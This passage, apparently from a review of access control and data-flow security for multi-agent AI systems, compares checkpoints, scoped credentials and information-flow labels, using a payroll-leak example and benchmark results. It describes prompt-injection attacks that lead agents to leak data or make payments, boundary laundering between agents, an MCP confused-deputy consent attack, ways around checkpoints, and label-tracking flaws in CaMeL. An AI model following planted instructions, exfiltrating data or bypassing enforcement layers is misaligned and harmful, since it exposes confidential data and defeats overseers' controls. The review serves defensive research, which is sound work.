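OpenAgentFlow's own records seem to help more on the 200 threat cases. It blocked about as many attacks as AgentSpec with history, but wrongly blocked three of the 47 harmless actions, while AgentSpec blocked 11. Tracking the source of each value probably lets it allow more harmless actions, though 47 cases is a small sample.

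All 18 of OpenAgentFlow's errors on the first set came from 20 deliberately difficult cases. Ten of these contained a disguised protected value. The two rule-based stages missed all ten, and the overall totals imply that the full system caught only two. The other ten contained harmless values that looked like protected ones, such as order numbers and room codes, and the system blocked every one. It made no errors on the remaining 280 cases, but this result is less impressive because Chen and colleagues built the set around situations that their rules cover.

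Payroll totals would probably be harder than most of these cases. A phone number is long, distinctive and usually copied whole. A budget report is full of numbers that someone has rounded or added up, and a harmless number may happen to equal a salary total.

#### AgentDojo-Traj

The second main test used 1,220 cases from AgentDojo-Traj, a public set based on AgentDojo. Each case gives a user's request, the interaction history and one pending tool call. The call is safe in 868 cases and unsafe in 352. OpenAgentFlow was right in 97.62% of cases, caught 96.59% of the unsafe calls and interfered with 1.96% of the safe ones.

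Staging made a clear difference here. When Qwen3.8-27B, the model OpenAgentFlow used at T4, judged every case directly, it was right 91.48% of the time and interfered with 11.41% of the safe calls, though it caught slightly more of the unsafe calls (98.58%) than OpenAgentFlow did. Within OpenAgentFlow, it had to judge only 502 cases, including 346 of the 352 unsafe calls. The choice of model also mattered, as the false intervention rate rose to 8.18% with Gemini 3 Flash at T4.

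These are the most impressive figures in the paper, but they have little bearing on the payroll email. Each case ran in its own session, and the comparison with recorded values at T2 played only a small part. The test mainly measured how well the system judges a single call when given its history, not whether it can follow a figure from one agent to another.

#### Android

Chen and colleagues also ran the checkpoint on an emulated Android phone, with agents that tapped through apps, called tools or did both. Of 100 runs, 98 produced a usable record. OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.50% of the attacks, which works out at 33 of 40, and wrongly blocked 3.45% of the harmless runs.

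The rate is lower partly because of how agents behave without a script. In one supposed attack, the agent read the contact list but never typed the number anywhere, so there was nothing to block, but the run still counted as a miss. When Chen and colleagues rescored the runs they reviewed by what the agents had actually done, overall accuracy rose from 90.82% to 92.86%. The Android runs are the only ones in which the system had to intercept live actions and translate them into events, and they all took place on one device that the researchers controlled. That is a simpler setting than three business platforms from different makers.

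### Depending on a single checkpoint

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, already uses a more limited central layer. Krishnaprasad's *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* describes how the company's platform routes all data access through one enforcement point, whether the request comes from a person, a program or an agent. An agent can retrieve only what the access rules permit, however it phrases the request. The account is Salesforce's own and includes no test results. The controls it lists, such as roles, record-level restrictions and masking of sensitive fields, apply to each request separately. Salesforce also records what agents do across systems, but it describes these records as a way to reconstruct and audit events afterwards. The platform has the central position that a governing layer needs, but Salesforce does not describe using it to stop a forbidden sequence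 of actions.

A central checkpoint also concentrates risk. If it fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them act unchecked, and Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where regulations require the checks. Tallam points out that anyone who takes control of the component that makes the decisions controls every decision. The checkpoint is also an attractive target because it has to keep information about payroll figures in its own memory to recognise them in an email.

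Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only actions that pass through the checkpoint, and that the layer can track provenance only where it can observe data. If the accounting agent's platform did not report its payroll query, the layer would receive the email with no reason to stop it. If the sales agent's platform sent mail by a route that bypassed the layer, the layer would not receive the email. An agent that can write and run code might also bypass the layer by contacting a mail server directly.

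## The case for permissions carried in credentials

The second view is that an agent's credential should specify what the agent may do, so that each tool can reject any request the credential does not cover. An agent that contacts a mail server directly may bypass the company's checkpoint, but the server still requires a credential, and it will reject an attempt to send mail if the credential covers only reading.

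The mailbox attack that Surapani and colleagues describe shows the appeal of carrying permissions in credentials. If the finance sub-agent's credential had allowed only reading, the payment service would have refused the payment, however persuasive the stranger's email was.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, turn this idea into a test for any system of agents. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, a well-governed system must keep the agent within the authority explicitly delegated to it, make a stolen credential useless to any other program, and record on whose authority each action took place. This standard is attractive mainly because it does not depend on making models resistant to prompt injection. If instructions in an email lead a model to propose a payment, the credential still determines whether that payment is permitted.

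### Bearer tokens and the alternatives

In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the agent an access token, often after the user has approved the request, and the agent presents it to the tool. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a token typically contains: the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the service that should accept it (the "audience") and the operations it permits (the "scope"). The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, and its authors work at companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud division. They insist that the language model must have no access to credentials. The software around the model attaches the token to each call, so a planted instruction cannot get the model to reveal it.

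Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. Bearer tokens also make careless delegation easy. If the main agent passes its own token to a sub-agent, the sub-agent can do everything the main agent can.

OAuth token exchange, defined in the standard RFC 8693, lets an agent pass on less authority than it holds. The agent sends its current token to the authorisation server and names the service and scope it needs, and the server returns a new token, which can carry narrower permissions. The new token can also list the agents that have handled the request. Liu (2026), in *OAuth Delegation Chain*, explains that the standard's "act" field can record that agent A delegated to agent B, which delegated to agent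 C. But IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposal from an individual contributor, points out that this field is only informational and cannot enforce narrowing along a chain of two or more steps. A service can read the names of A, B and C but cannot tell whether C received more authority than B had.

Another technique protects against theft by binding the token to one holder. The token refers to a cryptographic key, and the agent must prove with each request that it has the matching private key. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it without that private key. This would have reduced the risk from the long-lived credential in Google's Agent Development Kit project, although an attacker running commands on the same machine might still have been able to use the key.

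Capability tokens let the agents narrow authority themselves. The best-known design is the macaroon, to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but from which nobody can remove them. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes a signature from the token's identifier:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

HMAC is a standard function whose result is easy to compute with the key but infeasible to compute without it. Whoever adds a caveat *c* uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

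*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁), *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

The agent passes on the caveats and only the latest signature. A recipient with *s*₂ can add a third caveat but cannot drop the second, because that would require *s*₁. The service holds *K*, so it can recompute every signature and reject an altered token. Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at every step, while an agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting anyone. The drawback is that no server can block the delegation when it happens.

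### A delegation in three steps

Suppose the accounting agent gives the finance agent a token to fetch the salary totals from the payroll service, instead of sending the totals itself. The finance agent then asks a sub-agent to check one department's figure. The table shows the tokens, with invented scopes and times.

| Token | Holder | Scope | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| cap₁, from the head of finance | Accounting agent | Read individual salaries and all department totals for the quarter | 17:00 |
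| cap₂, from the accounting agent | Finance agent | Read all department totals for the quarter | 15:00 |
| cap₃, from the finance agent | Checking sub-agent | Read the engineering department's total for the quarter | 14:30 |

If each "cap" stands for the set of actions that a token permits, then

cap₃ ⊆ cap₂ ⊆ cap₁

An issuer can guarantee that a new token never allows more than the previous one by granting only the requested actions that the previous token also allows. If the previous token allows the set of actions cap₁ and the finance agent requests a set *r*, the agent receives cap₂ = cap₁ ∩ *r*. Even if it requests everything in the company, it receives no more than cap₁. Similarly, no token may expire later than the one before it. Because the holder changes at each step, the issuer has to bind each new token to the next agent's key.

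Suppose the sub-agent reads a planted note telling it to collect everyone's salary. The payroll service refuses the request because cap₃ covers only one total. If the sub-agent asks for a broader token, it can get nothing outside cap₃. If it sends its token to a stranger, the stranger can't use it without the key. None of these protections depends on the payroll service detecting the planted note. But until 14:30, the sub-agent can fetch the engineering total and put it anywhere its other permissions allow.

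### What the Model Context Protocol requires

In MCP, authorisation is optional under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026). A server that supports authorisation over the web should follow the specification's OAuth rules, while one that communicates with the agent through a local process should take its credentials from the computer's environment.

The strictest rules concern a token's audience, meaning the server it is issued for. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and a server must reject any token issued for another service. A token for the payroll server should therefore not open the mail server, even if the same agent uses both. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding the token it receives. If the payroll server has to call a bank, it needs a separate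 token from the bank's authorisation server.

Other protections are weaker. Agents present bearer tokens, and the core specification does not require them to prove that they are the rightful holders. A thief can therefore use a stolen payroll token at the payroll server until it expires. Short token lifetimes would help, but they are only recommended.

The specification also recommends that clients request only the scopes they need. But if a server does not name those scopes when it first asks for a token, the client requests every scope the server lists. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* justifies this on the grounds that a general-purpose client seldom knows which scopes matter, and that the user and authorisation server can still decide. It also describes listing every possible scope as a common mistake by servers. If a server makes this mistake and does not name the scopes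 needed, a client that follows the specification can end up with a very broad token.

When a token lacks scopes that a call needs, the server can list the missing ones. The client then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. An agent's authority therefore tends to grow during a job. This is the reverse of attenuation, but it is not privilege escalation, because each increase goes through the authorisation server.

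The Model Context Protocol specification also describes a confused deputy attack that exploits a user's earlier consent. An MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service may use a single identity for all of them. After a user approves one client, the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser and stops asking for consent. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code they can exchange for a valid token. The specification therefore requires the MCP server to obtain the user's consent for each client separately.

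The core specification covers a client, a server and the authorisation server that issues the token. It gives no procedure for the main part of the worked example, in which the accounting agent hands the finance agent a narrower version of its own token. When one server calls another, it must use a separate token, but the specification does not require the second token's scope to fit within the first's. Optional extensions add other mechanisms. SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, a security vendor's analysis, describes one that moves consent to a company's identity provider, and counts four gaps that remain even when every token is valid.

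Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without even requiring authentication. In the same survey, all 119 servers tested for flaws in their use of OAuth had at least one.

### Identity standards across platforms

The three agents in the payroll example run on different makers' platforms, each of which may have its own authorisation server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, set out how an agent on one platform can get a token for another:

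1. The agent sends its existing token to its own platform's authorisation server and names the other platform's server.
2. The first server checks the request and returns a signed grant addressed to the second. In the draft's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
3. The agent presents this grant to the second server, which verifies the signature and issues an access token of its own.
4. The agent uses that token at the tool it wants to reach.

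The first server must check that the requested scope is no more privileged than the original token's. The second must already trust the first server's signing keys, so the platforms need an arrangement before any agent can work across them. Both servers may change the token's contents, and the draft does not define how to represent the translated permissions, so a limit can be dropped during translation.

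This draft is close to becoming a standard. By August 2026 it had passed its main reviews and was awaiting final editing before publication, according to its entry in the IETF's register (Schwenkschuster and colleagues). It leaves the choice of token type open and acknowledges that bearer tokens are still the most widely deployed.

Work on agents specifically is at an earlier stage. The IETF's group on the identity of running programs has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The draft mostly combines existing standards, and recommends short-lived credentials, the cross-platform procedure above and "transaction tokens", which fix the details of one operation. If a token authorises a payment of €200, for example, an attacker who intercepts it cannot use it to pay €2,000.

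Other proposals try to enforce narrowing along the whole chain. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires each link to narrow the scope and keep or shorten the expiry, and the service checks every link instead of only the last. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* also limits the number of steps and builds on tokens bound to their holders. An IETF draft on attenuating agent tokens adds limits on the arguments of a tool call, which a service could check without contacting the original issuer. These are individual proposals that anyone may submit, and IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) counts several dozen of them on agent identity or delegation. Makers of agent platforms do not yet have one agreed format to build.

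NIST has mostly been asking questions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked how to handle delegated authority and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. The project's initial scope includes agents inside an organisation but excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

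### The review of four frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how far current agent software meets their standard. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling what agents do, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap.

They consider four threats: the confused deputy, token theft and reuse, a planted instruction that leads an agent to use permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its job requires. From these they derive eight requirements. The table's last column gives their ratings of MCP.

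| Requirement | What it demands | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Delegation record | Cryptographic evidence traces each agent's authority to a person's grant | Partial |
| R2: Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow authority | Absent |
| R3: Holder binding | A stolen token does not work for another program | Partial |
| R4: Short lifetimes | Tokens expire quickly | Provided |
| R5: Key rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial or absent |
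| R6: Revocation | Withdrawing authority takes effect promptly at every enforcement point | Partial or absent |
| R7: Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of delegation | Partial or absent |
| R8: Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure decides whether to allow an action | Partial |

MCP has two ratings for R5, R6 and R7 because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One rates MCP as partly meeting R5 and R6 but not R7, while the other rates it as partly meeting R7 but not R5 or R6. The R4 rating also seems too high, since MCP only recommends short-lived tokens. For R3, MCP ties a token to the server that accepts it, which limits where a thief can use the token, but does not tie it to the agent.

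LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default and left all four threats open. MCP left three open and partly addressed the fourth, token theft. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and found that calls outside the agent's task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. Because MCP is a protocol, its ratings describe what the specification provides, not what a particular product does.

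The finding about the toolkits is still plausible. Dantuluri and Sundi say that none of the three claims to be an authorisation system, and developers can add their own checks. They also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that none of the three toolkits it covered, including LangGraph, checked the actual arguments of each call by default. The review shows what developers get if they add nothing, but it does not show that companies' agents run without limits.

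### The broker test

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that uses no language model, to issue tokens and check every tool call. At each delegation it exchanges the current token for one that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the next agent. Before allowing a call, it checks the signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, who is presenting it, and the caveats.

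The comparison system gave the main agent one broad bearer token and passed it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool. It failed against all four threats, while the broker blocked them all. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a caveat or delegating someone else's token, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so holder binding is only as reliable as the system that identifies the calling program.

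In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent operated in an environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tools and resources. It could reach all 8,100 every time with the shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker, exactly matching the task it had received.

Both numbers follow largely from the set-up, since the token opens everything and a correct broker gives access to whatever the task allows. If the generated tasks had required 50 actions each, the second figure would have been about 50. Dantuluri and Sundi rightly put more weight on the finding that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task and does not grow as the company adds tools. That is a real advantage, but the test does not show how small a useful task can be. The test used no live model, and nobody had to decide which permissions a vague request such as "prepare the budget report" requires.

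The broker took about 2.6 microseconds to check a call and about 5.4 to exchange a token, so speed was not a problem. Dantuluri and Sundi have not released the code or connected the broker to any of the toolkits they reviewed, and the broker is separate from the product that VotalAI sells. Their design sends every tool call through the broker, so it still depends on a checkpoint. However, that checkpoint needs much less information than OpenAgentFlow because it evaluates the token and the proposed call without using the history of other agents' actions.

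### The payroll email with valid tokens

In the original payroll example, the head of finance's grant lets the accounting agent read payroll and the finance agent save a report to the shared folder. A sales manager's grant lets the sales agent open files in that folder and email customers. Even if every token is short-lived, bound to its holder and no broader than the grant behind it, the customer still gets the salary totals, because the payroll service, the folder and the mail server each check the token they receive and correctly accept it.

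Attenuation cannot prevent this because it compares each token only with the one before it. The sales agent's permission to send email is not derived from the accounting agent's permission to read payroll, so neither has to fit within the other. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records that a system needs here, one of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from and where it can go. In the payroll example, the sales agent receives the figures without ever receiving the authority to read payroll. The review lists limiting the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems. Booth and colleagues similarly ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user may see the result.

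Narrow tokens also allow misuse within a single grant. If an agent may pay any approved supplier up to €5,000, a planted instruction can get it to pay the wrong approved supplier €4,900. The token covers the payment, and the payment service cannot detect that the finance department intended something else. This limits the broker's success against the confused deputy, which Dantuluri and Sundi define as an authorised agent put to an unintended use. A broker that checks only a token's limits can block such a use only when it falls outside them.

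Defenders of this view can reply that the grants in these examples are too broad. To answer one customer's question, the sales agent needs that customer's records and permission to write to that customer. It may not need the shared folder. With a token for only this task, it would never have opened the report. A transaction token could also fix the recipient and the exact attachment, so the agent could not substitute another file.

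The first of these measures would stop the email, but it would also keep the sales agent from using the harmless version of the report, with the survey averages. It also requires someone to work out in advance what the task needs. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen before the agent requests a token, but they place it outside the scope of their draft. With the transaction token, the issuer must decide whether this attachment may go to this customer, but cannot tell from the file that its staff costs came from payroll.

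Dantuluri and Sundi's better reply is that credentials and information controls do different jobs. Their broker limits what an agent may do and on whose authority, and they expect companies to combine it with systems that control which data may influence which action. They also point out that a policy engine can apply its rules perfectly and still authorise the wrong party if it accepts a forged or overly broad credential. A governing layer therefore needs trustworthy credentials even if it can monitor every action.

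This reply is convincing for attacks that require extra authority, such as the payment in the mailbox example, which a read-only token would have stopped. It does not apply to the payroll email, because once the payroll service has returned the figure 412,600, the finance agent has it as ordinary text, and no agent needs a payroll token to repeat it.

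## The case for tracking the data

Credentials stop protecting a salary total once an agent has read it. Information-flow control, the third view, attaches the restriction to the data, so an agent can be allowed to read the total without also being allowed to send it to a customer. Software labels a value when a tool first reads it, applies the same label to everything derived from that value, and checks the label before any data is sent out.

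With this approach, a company only has to state who may see payroll data. It does not have to predict which agents will handle that data or take away permissions they need for other work. The restriction also still applies after changes that defeat value matching at a checkpoint. A phrase such as "about 0.9 million" looks nothing like the two salary totals it was derived from, but it inherits their label.

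A written warning in the text cannot replace this check. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents on 44 cases in which the sensitive text itself included a confidentiality notice and a ban on disclosure. Seven of the ten did worse on at least one of two privacy measures in these cases than in the rest of the benchmark. The sample is small, but the results suggest that software outside the model has to enforce the label.

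### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels with two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part lists who could have written it, which indicates how trustworthy it is. Simpler systems allow only two values for each part: public or confidential, and trusted or untrusted.

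Let *R*(*x*) be the permitted readers of *x* and *W*(*x*) its possible writers. When an agent combines *x* and *y*, the result gets the label

*R*(*xy*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

*W*(*xy*) = *W*(*x*) ∪ *W*(*y*)

When two inputs are combined, only people allowed to read both are allowed to read the result, and anyone who could have written either input may have influenced it. For systems with ranked levels, *SPA* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that a result is at least as confidential as its most sensitive input and no more trusted than its least trusted input.

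Before a tool sends data to a set of recipients *P*, the system checks that all of them may read it:

*P* ⊆ *R*(data)

For actions with serious consequences, such as payments, Costa and colleagues add a second check, which confirms that only trusted information influenced the call. The confidentiality check alone does not prevent prompt injection, because a stranger's email could still cause an agent to send a file, though only to someone entitled to read it.

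### The labels in the payroll example

In the payroll example, let *E* be the company's employees and *C* the customer's staff. Payroll information may not be sent outside the company, so the permitted readers of every payroll figure are *E*. Suppose the finance agent also uses a published industry survey. The example and its labels are invented.

| Step | Permitted readers | Possible writers | Result of the check |
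|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent reads the engineering total, 412,600 | *E* | Payroll office | No data leaves |
| Accounting agent passes the total to the finance agent | *E* | Payroll office | Allowed, since the finance agent works for employees |
| Finance agent reads the survey | Everyone | Survey's publisher | No data leaves |
| Finance agent writes the page on staff costs from both | *E* ∩ everyone = *E* | Payroll office, publisher | No data leaves |
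| Finance agent saves the report to the shared folder | *E* | Payroll office, publisher | Allowed, since only employees can open the folder |
| Sales agent reads the customer's question | *E* ∪ *C* | Customer | No data leaves |
| Sales agent drafts a reply with the report attached | *E* ∩ (*E* ∪ *C*) = *E* | Payroll office, publisher, customer | No data leaves |
| Sales agent tries to send the reply to the customer | *E* | Payroll office, publisher, customer | Blocked, since *C* is not within *E* |

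If the page contained only survey averages, everyone would be permitted to read it, the reply's permitted readers would be *E* ∪ *C*, and the email would be sent. The labels therefore distinguish two reports that look the same on the sales agent's platform.

Tracking data is difficult because nobody can reliably determine which parts of its input a language model used in an answer. A cautious system therefore gives each answer the combined label of everything in the model's context. If the sales agent has opened the payroll report and then writes "Your order arrives on Tuesday", that sentence counts as payroll data. CaMeL and Fides, two systems from 2025, reduce this problem by keeping some data out of the context of the model that plans the work.

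### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023, which divides the work between two models. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a short Python program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The planning model never reads what the tools return. A "quarantined" model reads that output, for example to summarise an email, but cannot call tools.

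An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks a policy before every tool call. One policy blocks an email if its contents derive from private data that the recipient isn't allowed to read. A planted instruction can affect a summary or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step to the program.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's original evaluation on the AgentDojo benchmark recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a document, and the instructions were malicious. CaMeL's developers consider this outside the threats it is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as an attack.

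Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the data policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 18 with each model. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only five of 622 attacks succeeded without them. In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairings, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain.

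On this benchmark, separating planning from data provides most of the protection, and the policies account for much of the lost work. But the payroll email involves no attacker, and sending the report could be part of the sales agent's original plan, so only a data policy would stop it.

### Fides

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Fides also attaches labels to messages, tool calls and results. When a result would make the context's label more restrictive, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading its contents.

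Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the hidden data. If a user asks for a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting, the agent has to find out whether each email requests one. Fides can have an isolated model answer only "yes" or "no", and record that restriction in the answer's label. A policy may then let the answer influence an action, because a planted instruction can at most switch the answer between "yes" and "no".

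Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. An agent without label checks allowed 152 successful attacks, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged. Fides allowed 21 with its policies off and none with them on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Task area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
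|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data let the agent complete some of the work that label checks would otherwise have blocked, except in travel. Many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, so the checks didn't reduce the work the ordinary agent completed there, while Fides did worse because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

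These results are better evidence of how Fides handles untrusted data than of how it protects confidential data, because in the tests it hid data only for being untrusted. Costa and colleagues also marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, so the labels were better than a company could expect to have.

Fides does not track indirect flows, in which an agent's choice of action reveals information. Suppose the sales agent sends a standard apology to the customer only if the engineering total exceeds 400,000. The apology contains no payroll data, but its arrival reveals that the total is above 400,000. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because they expect full protection to rule out almost any outside message after an agent has read confidential data. SPA tracks such choices, so an action that depends on confidential data inherits that data's restrictions.

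### From one agent to the next

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outside email address as well.

The database agent and the main agent both treated this text as data. But the main agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as its user's words and added the outside email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that almost any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if one of their tools returns untrusted data.

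Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. The receiving agent's planning model can read only the instruction channel, which must not depend on any tool's output. The data channel carries everything derived from tools, along with its labels. In the Slack example, the instruction would be "send the provided text to Julie", and the summary would travel in the data channel.

In tests with five models and 949 attacked tasks for each, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent separately lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The extra protection therefore lowers completion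 only modestly, at least for strong models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any data policies, so the results do not show how often multi-CaMeL would stop a leak such as the payroll email. The method also requires agents to form a tree, in which each agent takes requests from only one other. The finance and sales agents exchange no requests and only share a folder, an arrangement that Peters-Gill and colleagues leave for future work.

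*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the payroll case. It addresses harmful requests that agents split into steps that each look reasonable, such as retrieving a secret, rewriting it and sending it out. SafeFlow builds a graph whose nodes are tasks, messages, tool events and agent states. Labels pass along the links, so a rewritten summary inherits the label of its source, and retrieving a file adds that file's label.

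SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions, such as external emails, until it has checked the whole path leading to them. It blocks an email if protected data leads to it, unless the email is necessary for the task and the recipient is authorised. A model cannot remove a data label by giving an explanation.

Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. Agents using it completed 88.9% to 92.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 93.6% to 96.5% without a defence. Given the same labels and account of what happened, its rules always give the same decision. But unlike the data policies in CaMeL and Fides, SafeFlow relies on a language model to assign some of those labels and reconstruct what happened, so the model's mistakes can let an attack through.

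### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers any program an agent might write, not just one design. They created LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value, including the conversation with the model, has a label. They proved its central property in Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by computer.

The property is a form of noninterference. If two runs differ only in the engineering total the agent reads, 412,600 in one and 500,000 in the other, a customer who may not see payroll data should observe the same thing in both. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the theorem compares the probabilities of what the customer observes.

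Let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with an outcome that looks like *q* to the customer. The theorem guarantees a single distribution *ω*, with a total of at most 1, such that for every *q*

*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*)

If both runs always finish, this forces *μ* and *ν* to be identical. Otherwise, the difference between them has a limit:

Δ(*μ*, *ν*) ≤ ½(*d*(*μ*) + *d*(*ν*))

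Here Δ is the statistical distance between the distributions, and *d* is the probability that a run does not finish. If each run has a 10% chance of not finishing, the distance is at most 0.1. A run that a policy blocks counts as unfinished, so the absence of an email can still reveal something.

The theorem holds even if the model behaves badly, and it covers code that the model writes while running. But it assumes that the labels on incoming data are correct, and enforcing a company's policy also requires every sensitive tool to check them. If someone marked payroll totals as public, the theorem would still hold, but the customer would receive the totals. LLMbda also treats all data sources as part of one program, so the proof as it stands would not cover the payroll example, which spans three platforms from different makers.

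Formal proof is useful because tracking errors are easy to miss. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter updates a variable's label only on the branch of a program that it runs. If a secret causes the program to skip a change to a variable, the variable keeps its public label even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part that tracks labels, so an attacker could repeat such a leak and recover a bank balance bit by bit.

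An agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies enabled. This comparison somewhat favors LLMbda, because its agent enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Across three models, the LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks replaced a file whose payment instructions the user had asked the agent to follow, and the agent had marked the file's contents as trusted.

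### When labels spread too far

Since combining data can only add restrictions, labels tend to spread until agents can send very little, a problem researchers call label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured label creep in simulated networks of agents with no way to remove a label, by counting the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent was exposed to it.

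Routing work through intermediaries spread the labels further, because each intermediary picked up the labels of what it passed on. With five agents, 20 tool calls per task and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents and concentrating sensitive tools in a few of them reduced the spread. But adding agents with direct links created many more connections to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the spread completely.

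The simulation used no language models, and it counted every affected call as a loss, even calls that a policy would allow, such as saving the payroll report to an internal folder. The results are therefore better evidence of how far labels spread than of how much work they block.

Hiding data in variables, as Fides does, limits the spread of restrictive labels, as would giving the sales agent a fresh context for each customer. Costa and colleagues also point to a technique that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone, so the new answer can have a less restrictive label. *APPA* (2026) instead offers an agent permitted alternatives when an action is blocked. In one benchmark, agents using it completed between 176 and 180 of 200 tasks with no successful attacks. When the researchers removed the suggested alternatives, one model's completion rate fell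 from 88% to 35%.

### Who may lift a restriction

Even with less creep, some useful messages require an exception. For example, the head of finance may want to tell the customer that staff costs rose by 4%, but that percentage comes from payroll, so the combination rule keeps it inside the company. An exception is called declassification if it lets restricted data reach more people, and endorsement if it lets less trusted data influence a protected decision.

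Answers that each reveal little can together disclose a confidential figure. If an agent may reveal whether a salary total exceeds any chosen amount, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole-number total below one million. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a one-bit answer can release an entire confidential document, if the question is "is this draft approved for external release?" The system therefore has to check who has the authority to answer, as well as how long the answer is.

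*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) allows only trusted code to release data. A model may propose a value, but the code checks it and releases it only in a narrow format, such as a date range, to a named destination. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a person can approve one release of an exact message before a deadline. The source keeps its label, so a later message needs another check. The head of finance could approve the sentence about the 4% rise without making the salary totals public.

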